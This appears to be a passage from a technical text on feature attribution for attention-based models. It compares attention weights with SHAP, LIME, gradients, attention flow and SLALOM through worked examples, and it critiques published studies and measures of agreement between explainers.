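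$$f = \sum_j a_j u_j$$

where $a_j$ is the attention weight on token $j$. The value contribution $u_j$ is the number the output layer computes from the token's value vector, and it equals the output the network would give if that token had all the attention. Suppose an input has three tokens:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Value contribution | 0 | 2 | −4 |
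| Weight times value contribution | 0 | 0.6 | −0.4 |

The output is 0.2. Token 1 gets the most attention, although the output layer turns its value into zero, and token 3 gets the least, although it is the only token that lowers the output.

Computing Shapley values requires a rule for absent tokens. One rule is that an absent token keeps its attention weight but contributes zero. Each token then adds the same amount regardless of the order in which tokens are added, so the Shapley values are 0, 0.6 and −0.4. LIME gives the same three scores under this rule because its linear model can fit these outputs exactly. Both methods differ from attention because attention leaves out the value contribution.

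Another rule is to delete absent tokens. The softmax then shares out their attention among the remaining tokens, in proportion to the weights those tokens already had. With tokens 1 and 2 left, for example, the weights become 0.67 and 0.33. An attention layer with no tokens at all has no defined output, so the analyst has to choose one, here 0:

| Tokens present | Output |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| 1 | 0 |
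| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | −4 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.67 |
| 1 and 3 | −0.57 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.50 |
| All three | 0.20 |

The Shapley values are now about 0.25, 1.78 and −1.83. Token 1 gets credit because it takes attention away from the other tokens. If it joins token 3, the output rises from −4 to −0.57, an increase of 3.43. If it joins token 2, the output falls by 1.33, and if it joins both, it falls by 0.30. In two of the six possible orders token 1 comes first and changes nothing. The average over all six is

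$$\frac{0 + 0 - 1.33 + 3.43 - 0.30 - 0.30}{6} \approx 0.25$$

Token 1 therefore has a positive score mainly because it dilutes a strongly negative token. Its score also depends on the output chosen for the empty input. Raising that output lowers every token's score by a third of the increase, so token 1's score would be negative if the empty output were above about 0.75.

LIME changes under deletion too. If each deleted token halves the weight of an altered input, as in the earlier two-feature example, LIME gives the scores in the fourth row below:

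| Score | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| SHAP or LIME, absent tokens contribute zero | 0 | 0.60 | −0.40 |
| SHAP, absent tokens deleted | 0.25 | 1.78 | −1.83 |
| LIME, absent tokens deleted | 0.33 | 1.71 | −1.11 |
| Deleting only this token | −0.30 | 0.77 | −0.47 |

The last row gives the output of the full input minus the output without that one token. It equals

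$$f - f_{\text{without } i} = \frac{a_i\,(u_i - f)}{1 - a_i}$$

so a token raises the output of the full input only if its value contribution is higher than that output. Token 1's value contribution of 0 is below 0.2, which makes its score negative here, while SHAP and LIME give it a positive score because they also count its effect in smaller groups. All of these numbers are correct for the same network and the same input. An analyst who reports that token 1 "supports" the prediction has to say which comparison that refers to.

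### Gradients and LIME in a one-layer Transformer

Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024) proved general versions of these differences in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*. They studied a text classifier with one attention layer, several heads and a linear output layer. A classification token supplies the query, and the model classifies a review as positive or negative by the sign of its output.

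Their first theorem gives the gradient of the output with respect to a token's embedding $e_t$, the vector that enters the attention layer. For a single head it is

$$\nabla_{e_t} f = a_t\left[\,W_v^\top w + \frac{u_t - f}{\sqrt{d_k}}\,W_k^\top q\,\right]$$

where $W_v$ and $W_k$ are the value and key matrices, $q$ is the classification token's query and $w$ holds the weights of the output layer. A small change to the token has two effects. It changes the token's value, which gives the first term, and it changes the token's key, which moves attention toward the token or away from it and gives the second. Moving attention toward a token raises the output only if $u_t$ is greater than $f$, as in the formula for deleting a token.

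The attention weight multiplies the whole bracket, so gradients and attention weights tend to be correlated in this network. Lopardo and colleagues warn that this may not hold in deeper networks. The correlation fits Jain and Wallace's experiments, where attention agreed better with gradients when the encoder processed each word separately.

The formula also shows why a large gradient need not mean a large contribution. The term $W_v^\top w$ is the same for every token, so token 1 can have a large gradient even though it contributes nothing. The gradient measures how sensitive the output is to a change in the token, and a slightly different word in its place could still receive about 60% of the attention and have a nonzero value contribution.

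Many analysts multiply the gradient by the embedding to get one score per token. In this network, the result is

$$e_t^\top \nabla_{e_t} f = a_t u_t + a_t\,(u_t - f)\,z_t$$

where $z_t$ is the token's attention score before the softmax. The first term is the familiar product of weight and value contribution. If the three tokens have scores $z_t$ of 1.79, 1.10 and 0, which produce the weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the results are −0.22, 1.19 and −0.40. This gives yet another set of numbers for the same prediction.

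The second theorem concerns LIME, which in its standard form for text replaces every occurrence of a word with an unknown-word marker. For a single head, the leading term of the word's LIME score is proportional to

$$a_t u_t - a_t^{h} u_t^{h}$$

where $a_t^h$ is the weight the marker would receive at that position if markers filled the text, and $u_t^h$ is the marker's value contribution. LIME therefore compares the word with its replacement. A word scores near zero if its product of weight and value contribution is close to the marker's, even if both are large.

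The three-token input is too short for the theorem to hold accurately, but it can illustrate the effect. Suppose three markers would share attention equally, and each had a value contribution of 0.3. Each marker's product is then one third of 0.3, or 0.1, and subtracting that from each token's product gives −0.1, 0.5 and −0.5. Token 1 now appears to count against the prediction only because the marker's product is slightly positive.

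### The missing sign and the later layers

Attention weights cannot be negative, so they cannot separate evidence for a prediction from evidence against it. Lopardo and colleagues show this with a film review containing the words "questionable" and "popular". All the methods they compared gave "questionable" a high score, but only LIME and the gradient times the embedding marked it as negative. Only the mean and maximum of the attention weights ranked "popular" first.

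Attention weights also leave out everything that happens after the attention layer. In the one-layer network, only the value matrix and the output layer remain, and they already reduce token 1's contribution to zero. A deep network has many more operations that can strengthen, cancel or reverse what attention passes on. Lopardo and colleagues cite work by Wen and colleagues, who found that Transformers learning a simple language of nested brackets could reach very different solutions. One layer's attention pattern could be almost random in a network that was still highly accurate.

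*Attention Flows for General Transformers* (Metzger et al., 2022) describes a sentiment classifier built on the language model RoBERTa. For the sentence "John is a good killer.", the classifier gave the label "positive" a probability below 1%. Adding a smiling emoji at the end raised the probability to 59%. Attention flow, which treats attention weights as the capacities of pipes, still ranked "killer" highest among the ordinary tokens and gave the emoji a low score. A few heads sent all their flow to the emoji, but averaging over heads hid this. This single example doesn't show how often attention flow gives a low score to the token that changed the label.

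Multiplying each weight by its value contribution would correct both faults in the one-layer network. In deeper networks, a token's contribution to the final output is harder to determine. In 2020, Kobayashi and colleagues proposed a partial correction that uses the length of the weighted value vector instead of the weight alone. This gives a low score to a token with a large weight and a tiny value vector, but a length has no sign. It could also give a high score to a token whose value vector is long but has no effect on the output layer.

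*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) treats the attention weights of individual heads as features and learns how to combine them to predict how the model's output changes when parts of the input are removed. The resulting scores are about as good as those of methods that need much more computation. Attention weights thus contain useful information about a token's effect, but using it requires learning from the model's outputs how much each head matters.

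Lopardo and colleagues conclude that LIME and gradients offer more insight than attention weights. Their theorems support this for the network they analysed, which has one layer, no residual connections and no further nonlinear steps. The LIME theorem also requires many perturbed samples, a wide kernel and a long text in which no word occurs twice.

The theorem also assumes that the text sits in a much longer window whose empty positions receive attention. Replacing a few words then hardly changes the total that the softmax divides by, so the formula leaves out dilution. This matters for the three-token example because many real systems give empty positions no attention. If such a system deletes a token with a weight of 0.6, the remaining weights grow by a factor of 2.5. If the token's weight is 0.01, they grow by only 1%. The formula is therefore more realistic for long texts with evenly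 spread attention than for inputs with a few dominant elements.

Lopardo and colleagues allowed repeated words in their experiments and still found that the formula matched LIME well. They illustrate this with a review of 99 tokens and 71 distinct words. Over the test set, the average distance between the predicted and actual lists of scores was 0.81, which is hard to judge without knowing how large the scores usually are.

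### Can attention scores be Shapley values?

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021) asked in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* whether attention scores could be Shapley values for some choice of players and payoff. Shapley values are unique for a given game, so such scores would not be open to Jain and Wallace's objection that different attention weights can give the same prediction.

Raw attention weights cannot be Shapley values unless every token receives the same amount of attention, according to a proof that defines a group's payoff as the total attention given within it. The proof uses the efficiency axiom, which requires the scores to add up to the total payoff. A token that attends to others always gives out weights that sum to one, so it adds exactly 1 to the payoff of any group it joins, and its Shapley value must be 1. But tokens receive different amounts of attention, so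 their attention scores cannot all be 1. A token that receives attention but gives none adds nothing to the payoff, because the other tokens would redistribute its share if it were absent. Its Shapley value must therefore be zero, even though its attention score is not.

This proof depends on the chosen payoff. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky go too far in stating that no game has attention weights as its Shapley values. If a group's payoff is the sum of its members' original weights, the Shapley values are those same weights, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Any list of numbers can be made into Shapley values this way. Eggen and colleagues repeat the negative result, although the first of the games they build from attention matrices is a sum of this kind.

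Ethayarajh and Jurafsky also proved that the effect of deleting a single token is generally not a Shapley value. They describe two tokens that play the same critical part in a prediction, either of which would be enough on its own. Deleting only one changes nothing, so each scores zero by that measure, but their Shapley values are equal and above zero.

Their positive result was about attention flow. They considered tokens in the same layer and defined a group's payoff as the total flow passing through its members. They argued that blocking one token does not affect the flow through the others, because tokens in the same layer are not connected. Each token would then add its own flow whatever order the tokens joined the group in, so that flow would be its Shapley value.

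Metzger and colleagues pointed out the mistake a year later. Tokens in the same layer can compete for capacity in later layers. In their example, two tokens can each send 0.5 to a third, which can pass on only 0.5 in total. Whichever joins first adds 0.5, and the other adds nothing.

In *Generalized Attention Flow*, Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025) also found that the largest flow through a network need not be unique. They built each flow network in two equivalent ways, with the connections running in opposite directions. The total flow was always the same, but its division among the connections differed for every combination of text length and number of layers they tried. Since Shapley values are unique, the flows cannot be Shapley values as Ethayarajh and Jurafsky defined them.

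The two-layer, two-word network used earlier to introduce attention flow shows how much this can matter. At most 1.0 can flow from the final vector to the two words together:

| Calculation | Word 1 | Word 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest flow to each word separately | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| One largest joint flow | 1.00 | 0 |
| Another largest joint flow | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Shapley values, recomputing the flow for each group | 0.70 | 0.30 |

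Both joint flows reach the maximum total, yet they rank the words in opposite orders. A program that solves the problem once would return one of these flows, or one in between, with no indication that others exist. Abnar and Zuidema's original scores, in the first row, are unique, but they are not the Shapley values of the game either.

Azarkhalili and Libbrecht's repair adds a term that rewards flows for staying away from the limits of each pipe:

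$$\max_f \;\; |f| + \mu \sum_e \bigl[\log f_e + \log(c_e - f_e)\bigr]$$

Here $|f|$ is the total flow, $f_e$ is the flow through pipe $e$, $c_e$ is the pipe's capacity, and $\mu$ is a small positive number. The logarithms fall toward minus infinity as a pipe becomes empty or full. This makes the problem strictly concave, so it has exactly one solution. In the two-word example, the solution would lie between the two joint flows in the table.

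They then prove that the repaired flows are Shapley values. They compute the flow once and define a group's payoff as the sum of its members' flows, so each token adds the same amount whatever order the tokens join in. Metzger and colleagues had used a similar sum, with a separate flow for each token, and called the link to Shapley values trivial. The proof establishes that the axioms hold for the sum of flows, but not that the flows follow the classifier's output. With a single attention layer, for instance, the flow to each token is its attention weight, so token 1 would still come first.

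Masking tests give some evidence on that question. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht masked the highest-ranked 10% to 90% of tokens in five text classification datasets and measured how far the probability of the predicted class fell, a form of comprehensiveness. These are the averages over the five datasets:

| Method | Average fall in probability |
|---|---|
| Repaired flow, attention times gradient | 0.438 |
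| KernelSHAP | 0.372 |
| Repaired flow, attention only | 0.364 |
| LIME | 0.355 |
| Raw attention | 0.343 |

The repair alone did not make attention flow perform better than KernelSHAP. The large improvement came from gradient-weighted attention. That version had the best result on four of the datasets, but two other methods did better on the Yelp restaurant reviews. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht suspect that slang and typing errors in the reviews explain the weaker result, but they did not test this.

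### Averages and sums

The dilution in the three-token example points to a wider problem with additive explanations. LIME fits a model in which each feature adds or subtracts a fixed amount, and people often read SHAP charts the same way. But an attention layer computes a weighted average, in which adding one token reduces the weights of all the others.

The SHAP scores here are correct Shapley values, but the axioms do not guarantee that subtracting a token's score from the full output predicts the output without that token. Removing token 3, which scores −1.83, raises the output from 0.20 to 0.67, whereas subtracting its score gives 2.03. Removing token 1, which scores 0.25, raises the output to 0.50, although subtracting its score would lower it slightly.

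Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024) proved this mismatch between attention and additive models in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*. In a text of one repeated word, every copy has the same value vector. The attention weights sum to one, so the weighted average is that same vector whether the word appears once or ten times. All later steps therefore receive the same input and produce the same output. An additive model would add the word's score again with each copy, so the two models must disagree unless that score is zero. The argument also holds for several heads and layers, because each layer passes on identical vectors.

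They give an example from a four-layer BERT model that classifies sentiment. The scores are log odds, the logarithm of the probability of "positive" divided by the probability of "negative":

| Text | BERT | Additive model | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| perfect | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| perfect perfect | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| worst | −2.6 | −2.6 | −2.6 |
| worst worst | −2.5 | −2.5 | −2.6 |
| worst perfect | 0.0 | −2.6 | −0.05 |

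Here the additive model can give a word a different score in each position. To match the first four rows, it has to score "perfect" at zero and "worst" at 0.1 when they are in second position. It then predicts −2.6 for "worst perfect", far from BERT's 0.0. An average with equal weights comes close on every row.

The proof applies only to networks that handle texts of different lengths, so it covers less than the paper's title suggests. If every input has the same number of elements, an attention layer can weight them equally and a later layer can multiply the resulting average by the number of elements, which gives their sum. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) describes a one-layer, one-head Transformer with 760 parameters that learned to add and subtract two integers with almost no error, using inputs that always had three tokens. The sepsis network CNN-ViT always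 receives twelve time blocks, so the proof does not rule out that it could learn an additive rule either.

The proof also leaves out the codes for word position and the classification token that precedes every text. With equal attention, the weight on that token would be 1/2 for a one-word text, 1/3 for two words and 1/4 for three. A later layer could in principle work out the length from this weight and turn the average back into a sum. Leemann and colleagues argue that networks of realistic size cannot reverse the softmax for every possible text, but recovering a sum requires little more than the length. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether trained Transformers behave like averages.

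In their main experiment, Leemann and colleagues trained BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2 on artificial texts that followed an additive rule. Each of ten words had a fixed score, such as 1.5 for "perfect" and −1.5 for "worst", and the sum of the scores in a text determined the probability of a positive label. When they tested texts containing only "perfect", the Transformers gave almost the same output regardless of length, while a simple fully connected network came close to the correct sum.

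The Transformers' output stayed flat however many times a word was repeated, and KernelSHAP divided that output among the copies. If the output is 2.5 and the empty input has a score of 0, a single "perfect" gets 2.5, each of two copies gets 1.25 and each of ten gets 0.25. The true score of each copy is always 1.5. SHAP describes the trained model correctly here, but a scientist who used it to learn the rule behind the data would overestimate the word's effect in short texts and underestimate it in long ones.

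Texts of repeated words are an extreme test. "Perfect" made up one word in twenty in the training data, so a random ten-word text would consist entirely of "perfect" about once in ten trillion times. Ordinary texts of the same type as the training data provide more convincing evidence. Leemann and colleagues fitted both an additive model and a weighted average to the Transformers' outputs for 10,000 such texts. The weighted average had a lower squared error for all twelve networks, with reductions ranging from 72% for a one-layer BERT to 11% for a two-layer GPT-2. An additive description was therefore clearly inadequate for BERT, but not much worse than the weighted average for some versions of GPT-2.

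### Giving each token two scores

Leemann and colleagues propose replacing the single score with two. Their method, SLALOM, describes a model's output as

$$F = \sum_i \alpha_i\, v_i, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{\exp(s_i)}{\sum_j \exp(s_j)}$$

SLALOM fits the one-layer network from the beginning of this section to the outputs of a larger model, without using the larger model's internal weights. The value score $v_i$ is the output for a token on its own, and the importance score $s_i$ determines how much that token counts when others are present. In one film review, for example, SLALOM gave "the" a positive value but very low importance, so other words easily outweighed it.

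For the three-token example, five queries are enough to find all the scores. Running each token alone gives the values 0, 2 and −4. Tokens 1 and 2 together give 0.67, which is a third of the way from 0 to 2, so token 1 has twice the weight of token 2. Tokens 1 and 3 together give −0.57, which is a seventh of the way from 0 to −4, so token 1 has six times the weight of token 3. With weights in the ratio 6 : 3 : 1, the three values reproduce every row of the output table except the one for the empty input, whose output is arbitrary.

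This minimal procedure is numerically unstable on real models, so Leemann and colleagues fit the scores to thousands of model outputs. SLALOM-eff, the faster version, runs the model on random pairs of tokens from the text, while SLALOM-fidel runs it on copies of the text with a few tokens deleted.

One test measured how well the scores predict the change in output when up to ten random tokens are deleted. SLALOM-fidel's squared error was up to 70% lower than that of the next best method, which passes relevance scores backward through the network. LIME and KernelSHAP had larger errors than both. The test favors SLALOM-fidel, which learns from small deletions of the same kind. The comparison on artificial texts was fairer because both models were fitted to the same outputs.

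For ranking tokens, SLALOM had no clear advantage. Leemann and colleagues combined SLALOM's two scores into one and tested the resulting ranking on film reviews. SLALOM-fidel and SHAP both averaged 0.032 over the three language models, and LIME averaged 0.094 (lower is better). LIME did badly only on GPT-2 and was about as good as the others on BERT and DistilBERT. SLALOM therefore helps an analyst more with predicting the effect of removing words than with finding which words matter most.

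The formula for the combined score also contains a slip. Leemann and colleagues correctly find that slightly increasing a token's presence changes the output by $\alpha_i(v_i - F)$. They then rank tokens by $\alpha_i v_i$, as if the two were proportional, which drops the $-\alpha_i F$ term that accounts for dilution. In the three-token example, the correct expression gives −0.12, 0.54 and −0.42, and theirs gives 0, 0.60 and −0.40. Both rank the tokens in the same order here, but the rankings can differ when the output is far from zero.

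With 5,000 samples, SLALOM-eff took 2.0 seconds per explanation, SLALOM-fidel 3.8, LIME 3.9 and SHAP 11.6. The language models in the main tests were small, with two layers for the film reviews and six for the restaurant reviews. Leemann and colleagues also applied SLALOM to BLOOM, a language model with about 7 billion parameters, but there they tested only plausibility, meaning whether the scores matched the words people had marked as relevant.

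SLALOM scores a text as a weighted average of its words' scores, so the result can never be lower than the lowest word score or higher than the highest. If a model gives "not" a score of −0.5 and "good" a score of 2, SLALOM must place "not good" between the two, while a good sentiment model would probably put it well below −0.5. Leemann and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not cover the meaning of phrases. To explain "not good" correctly, an analyst would have to treat the phrase as one feature or add a score for the pair.

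## Comparing attention with SHAP: what agreement and disagreement show

A side-by-side hybrid gives users two rankings of the same inputs, and developers often treat a match between them as confirmation. Taparugssanagorn and colleagues write that agreement between SHAP and attention strengthens interpretability, while disagreement should not count as a failure of the model. An analyst judging a match needs to know how close it is and how easily it could arise for other reasons.

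### Measuring agreement

Attention weights have no sign, so analysts usually drop the sign of SHAP scores before comparing the two. *Attention-Based Explainability for Structure-Property Relationships* (2025), for instance, ranks the parts of a spectrum by absolute SHAP value. Such a comparison does not show whether a feature raises or lowers the output.

The most common measure is Spearman's rank correlation. For $n$ features whose ranks differ by $d_i$, it is

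$$r_s = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Suppose attention and SHAP rank five measurements as follows:

| Measurement | Rank by attention | Rank by SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | 1 | 2 |
| Lactate | 2 | 1 |
| Arterial pressure | 3 | 3 |
| Glucose | 4 | 5 |
| Temperature | 5 | 4 |

Four of the ranks differ by one, so the correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. The two methods rank different features first, even though this correlation suggests strong agreement. Kendall's τ is lower, at 0.6, because eight of the ten pairs are in the same order and two are reversed.

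Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, asked 25 data scientists what they count as disagreement between explanations. Most (84%) said that explanations disagree when their top features differ. The paper turns the answers into six measures, including Spearman's correlation. Another of the six, feature agreement, is the share of the top $k$ features that two explanations have in common. In the example it is 0 for the top feature, 1 for the top two or three, and 0.75 for the top four. Rank agreement counts only features in the same position, which gives 0.2 for all five. An analyst who picks the measure and $k$ after seeing the rankings can therefore report agreement as low as 0 or as high as 1.

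Chance also produces some agreement. Of the 120 possible orders of five features, 8 have a correlation of at least 0.8 with any given order, so two unrelated rankings reach that level about one time in 15. With 40 features, chance correlations have a standard deviation of only 0.16, so a correlation of 0.8 would be extremely unlikely.

The overlap expected by chance depends on how many features there are to choose from. Krishna and colleagues compared the top five features in data with only seven. Two random sets of five would share 71% of their features on average, and always at least 60%. Two random rankings would have a rank agreement of 14% on average. So at least part of the gap Krishna and colleagues find between feature agreement and the lower rank agreement comes from the measures themselves.

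Long rankings have the opposite problem, since most features matter little and their order is largely noise. Suppose two methods agree on the three most important words of a 20-word sentence, and on their order, but rank the other 17 at random. Of the 190 pairs of words, 54 are in the same order in both rankings. The other 136 are equally likely to match or differ, so they cancel out on average and τ averages only about 0.28. In *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) show a real sentence for which τ averaged 0.01 across six methods, although five of the six highlighted the word "technically".

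### What the sepsis study compared

Taparugssanagorn and colleagues compare attention and SHAP for their sepsis network only in words, without giving a correlation coefficient or a measure of overlap. They report that the two methods agreed on heart rate, arterial pressure, oxygen saturation and lactate but disagreed on glucose and white blood cell count. Respiratory rate and temperature also sometimes received moderate attention despite low SHAP ranks.

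Readers cannot check this from the published attention scores, which cover only six variables: heart rate (0.214), arterial pressure (0.196), oxygen saturation (0.181), lactate (0.167), respiratory rate (0.142) and temperature (0.100). These six scores add up to exactly 1, although the study describes scaling the scores to sum to 1 over all 40 variables. Either the other 34 variables received no attention, or Taparugssanagorn and colleagues scaled the scores over these six alone. Glucose and white blood cell count have no published score, so readers cannot tell how much the two methods differed on them. It is also unclear how a network that attends to blocks of time can produce a score for each variable.

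If SHAP's top six were the four shared variables plus glucose and white blood cell count, the two lists would have four of six variables in common. Two random sets of six out of 40 would share about one, so the overlap is unlikely to be due to chance. But SHAP also ranked much the same variables near the top in the study's networks without attention, such as the LSTM. These variables probably carry much of the information in the data, in which case many methods would pick them out, including methods that aren't faithful to the model.

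How often staff take each measurement could also affect its ranking. Nurses record vital signs frequently, but laboratory values are missing for long periods. Taparugssanagorn and colleagues suggest that attention gives vital signs more weight for this reason. They use the idea to explain the disagreement over glucose, but they did not test it. The same effect could also have produced some of the agreement on heart rate, blood pressure and oxygen saturation. One test would be to keep only every twelfth heart rate reading, fill the gaps as before and see whether heart rate falls in both rankings.

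The study's rank correlation of 0.91 measures only the stability of SHAP across different splits of the data, not its agreement with attention. An explainer that ignored the network and ranked variables by how often staff measured them would also score close to 1, because measurement habits hardly differ between splits. The training sets also overlap, and in five-fold cross-validation, for example, any two share three quarters of their patients. A faithful explainer could score lower than 0.91 if networks trained on different splits relied on different variables.

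### Pedestrians around Tokyo stations

Nakayama, Kanamori and Yan (2026), in *Ring-based Spatial Transformer*, found a more striking disagreement. They trained a Transformer to predict the number of walking trips around 100 railway stations in Tokyo. They divided the area around each station into eight rings, each 100 metres wide, and recorded the floor area of 15 building types in each. The network attends to the rings, while SHAP scores all 120 combinations of ring and building type.

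The ring nearest the station received the most attention, 0.155, but only one of its features, the floor area of detached housing, was among SHAP's top 20. SHAP ranked commercial floor area 700 to 800 metres away highest. Nakayama and colleagues say the cause is unclear. The conflict may be real, because a token can receive most of the attention and contribute nothing, as in the one-layer network.

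However, the evidence for a disagreement is weaker than it looks. If attention were spread evenly, each ring would receive 0.125. The third-highest ring received 0.124, so the weights were almost even. If SHAP's ranking were random, its top 20 features would include an average of 2.5 from each ring, and a given ring would have one or none about a quarter of the time. Nakayama and colleagues also averaged attention over all 100 stations but computed SHAP for only the 20 test stations.

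The two charts also use different units. Fifteen small contributions from one ring could add up to a large one without any of them reaching the top 20. Running SHAP with each ring as a single feature would make the comparison fair. Eight rings have only 256 subsets, few enough to calculate the SHAP values exactly.

The choice of network is another reason for caution. Nakayama and colleagues trained 30 versions on different splits and explained the one with the best test result. It accounted for 84% of the variation in trips at its test stations, while the average over all 30 was 15%. Charts from the other 29 might look quite different. Nakayama and colleagues rely on SHAP because of its axioms, and use it to question the policy of concentrating buildings close to stations. But the axioms only govern how SHAP divides up the network's output, so they cannot make up for a network that usually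 predicts poorly.

### Attention and permutation importance

An older result is more favourable to attention. Gorishniy, Rubachev and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Deep Learning Models for Tabular Data*, introduced the FT-Transformer, which treats each column of a table as a separate element. To get one importance score per column, they averaged the classification token's attention over all heads, layers and rows:

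$$p_j = \frac{1}{nHL}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{l=1}^{L} a^{(i,l,h)}_{cj}$$

They compared the resulting ranking with permutation importance, which shuffles the values in one column and measures how much worse the predictions become. On a dataset of California house prices, the rank correlation averaged 0.81 over five training runs (standard deviation 0.05). Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients along a line from a reference input to the actual one, reached 0.84 (standard deviation 0.08). Given this spread, the two methods did about equally well.

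Permutation importance is a better standard than another explainer's chart because it directly measures how the network's errors change when a column is shuffled. Its weakness is that shuffling can create unrealistic rows when columns are correlated. The house price data have only eight features, but two unrelated rankings of eight features would reach a rank correlation of 0.81 about once in 100 times.

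As Gorishniy and colleagues note, this result does not mean that attention and Integrated Gradients rank the features alike. Two rankings that correlate at 0.81 and 0.84 with a third can correlate with each other as weakly as 0.36. The scores are also averages over a whole dataset. They could show, with little computation, which columns a network uses in general, but a nurse needs to know which columns it used for one patient.

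Later work on a similar design found less agreement. Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, trained Transformers to predict people's age from substances produced by metabolism, again with one element per variable. Attention rollout and GradientSHAP agreed on some of the highest-ranked variables, but their full rankings were only weakly correlated. The two studies do not contradict each other, because they summarise attention differently and compare it with different things, but a developer cannot assume that the 0.81 will hold for another network or explainer.

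### Explainers also disagree with each other

After Jain and Wallace argued in 2019 that attention should agree with other measures of importance, some researchers began to use higher agreement as evidence that they had made attention more faithful. *Order in the Court* tested this assumption by comparing the explainers with one another as well as with attention. It covers LIME, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT (the method behind DeepSHAP), GradientSHAP and DeepSHAP on five text datasets. It used raw attention weights for the recurrent network and attention rollout for DistilBERT. The table gives the average τ.

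| Comparison | Recurrent network | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Attention with the explainers | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| The explainers with each other | 0.43 | 0.11 |

On DistilBERT, attention agreed with the explainers slightly more than the explainers agreed with each other. If low agreement disqualified attention, it would disqualify nearly all the other methods too. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* reports the same correlations, so the two papers describe the same experiment.

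Another likely cause of the low figure for attention in the recurrent network is that the network hardly depended on its learned weights. Replacing them with equal weights changed accuracy by less than 0.01 on every dataset. This cause does not apply to DistilBERT, where equal weights reduced accuracy by as much as 0.18.

Krishna and colleagues found similar disagreement with other data and models. For a network that sorts news articles by topic, they compared the top 11 words, about a quarter of an average text. Most pairs of explainers put fewer than 10% of those words in the same position. On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP agreed much more closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90 between their scores for whole regions. The correlation was 0.001 between two gradient methods that scored individual pixels. These comparisons use different explainers, so they don't isolate the effect of the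 number of features, but they fit the general pattern that explainers agree less on long rankings.

Neely and colleagues make the more basic objection that using agreement as a test assumes that one ideal ranking exists and that a good method should come close to it. A ranking captures only a small part of what a network does, so several rankings may be equally faithful. In one of their examples, a network judges whether one sentence follows from another. If two words, one in each sentence, together create a contradiction, there may be no right answer about which matters more.

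Disagreement is more informative when two methods are supposed to estimate the same quantity. GradientSHAP and DeepSHAP both approximate Shapley values, but on DistilBERT the τ between them ranged from 0.04 to 0.18. If they use the same reference input and the same rule for absent features, at least one must approximate Shapley values poorly. *Order in the Court* concludes only that users cannot treat the two as interchangeable.

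### Do the methods answer different questions?

Taparugssanagorn and colleagues say that SHAP and attention can disagree because SHAP describes contributions to the output, whereas attention describes how the network weighs information internally. Biccari and colleagues take a similar view and use rollout only to study how attention spreads information between variables, not to measure each variable's contribution to the output.

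The explanation is mathematically correct, since the formulas that Lopardo and colleagues derived for attention, gradients and LIME differ. A preliminary analysis by Eggen and colleagues also gives it some experimental support. In a few sample sentences, they found weak and inconsistent correlations between raw attention and Shapley interaction values, which score pairs of words. The correlations were stronger when they used the gradient of the output with respect to the attention weights, as expected if raw attention disagrees with SHAP partly because it ignores the output.

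If attention and SHAP measure different things, a match between them does not confirm an explanation, just as a mismatch does not refute one. Anyone who treats agreement as evidence for an explanation must also treat disagreement as evidence against it. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that both charts are faithful. Suppose also that the top features match in 80% of cases when both are faithful and in 60% when at least one is not, because both methods favour variables that change a lot. A match then raises the probability that both are faithful to 57%, and a mismatch lowers it to 33%. Both results would be weaker evidence if the two match rates were closer together.

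### What to do with each result

| Result | Next step |
|---|---|
| Same top features in the same order | Compare the match with chance, look for a shared cause and test the top features on the network |
| Same top features, different order further down | Show only the top features |
| Different top features | Check units, cases and noise, then change the disputed features and watch the prediction |
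| Two SHAP estimators differ | Use the same reference input and add samples; if they still differ, look for an error in one of them |

When the top features differ, the analyst should first check that both charts use the same cases, output and units, which the charts for the Tokyo stations did not. Correlated features are worth grouping, since attention may rank one blood pressure reading highest and SHAP another.

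Random noise also limits how well two rankings can agree. Comparing SHAP runs with different seeds, before comparing SHAP with attention, shows how much agreement is possible. If two SHAP runs have a correlation of 0.5, even a ranking identical to the noise-free SHAP ranking would reach only about 0.7 with a single run. An attention ranking with a correlation of 0.6 would then be close to the maximum.

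If the disagreement remains, testing the network directly can help settle it. In the sepsis case, the analyst could replace a patient's glucose readings with typical values and see whether the predicted risk changes. If it does, the network depends on glucose for that patient, and an attention chart that leaves glucose out should not appear on the ward as a list of reasons for the alert. Each test covers only one feature for one patient, so choosing between the methods requires many tests or a task where the correct explanation is already known.

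In practice, people often choose between conflicting explanations in other ways. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and data scientists pairs of explanations for a network that labels defendants as high or low risk of reoffending. When the explanations disagreed, 32% of the reasons for choosing one were that it fitted the participant's intuition better, 33% concerned the method's theory or publication date, and 23% were that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. Of the fourteen participants who had met such disagreements in their own work, seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve them, and only two suggested measuring faithfulness.

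Neely and colleagues also recommend trying several explainers and asking people whether the results match their intuition, possibly alongside diagnostic tests. Asking people checks plausibility, but it is risky because the explanation that looks wrong may be the one that reveals a fault. One participant in Krishna and colleagues' study noticed that an explanation gave weight only to age and race, and took this as a possible sign of biased data. Another participant might have rejected the same chart in favour of one that emphasised previous offences. If the network did rely on race, choosing the second chart would have hidden that.

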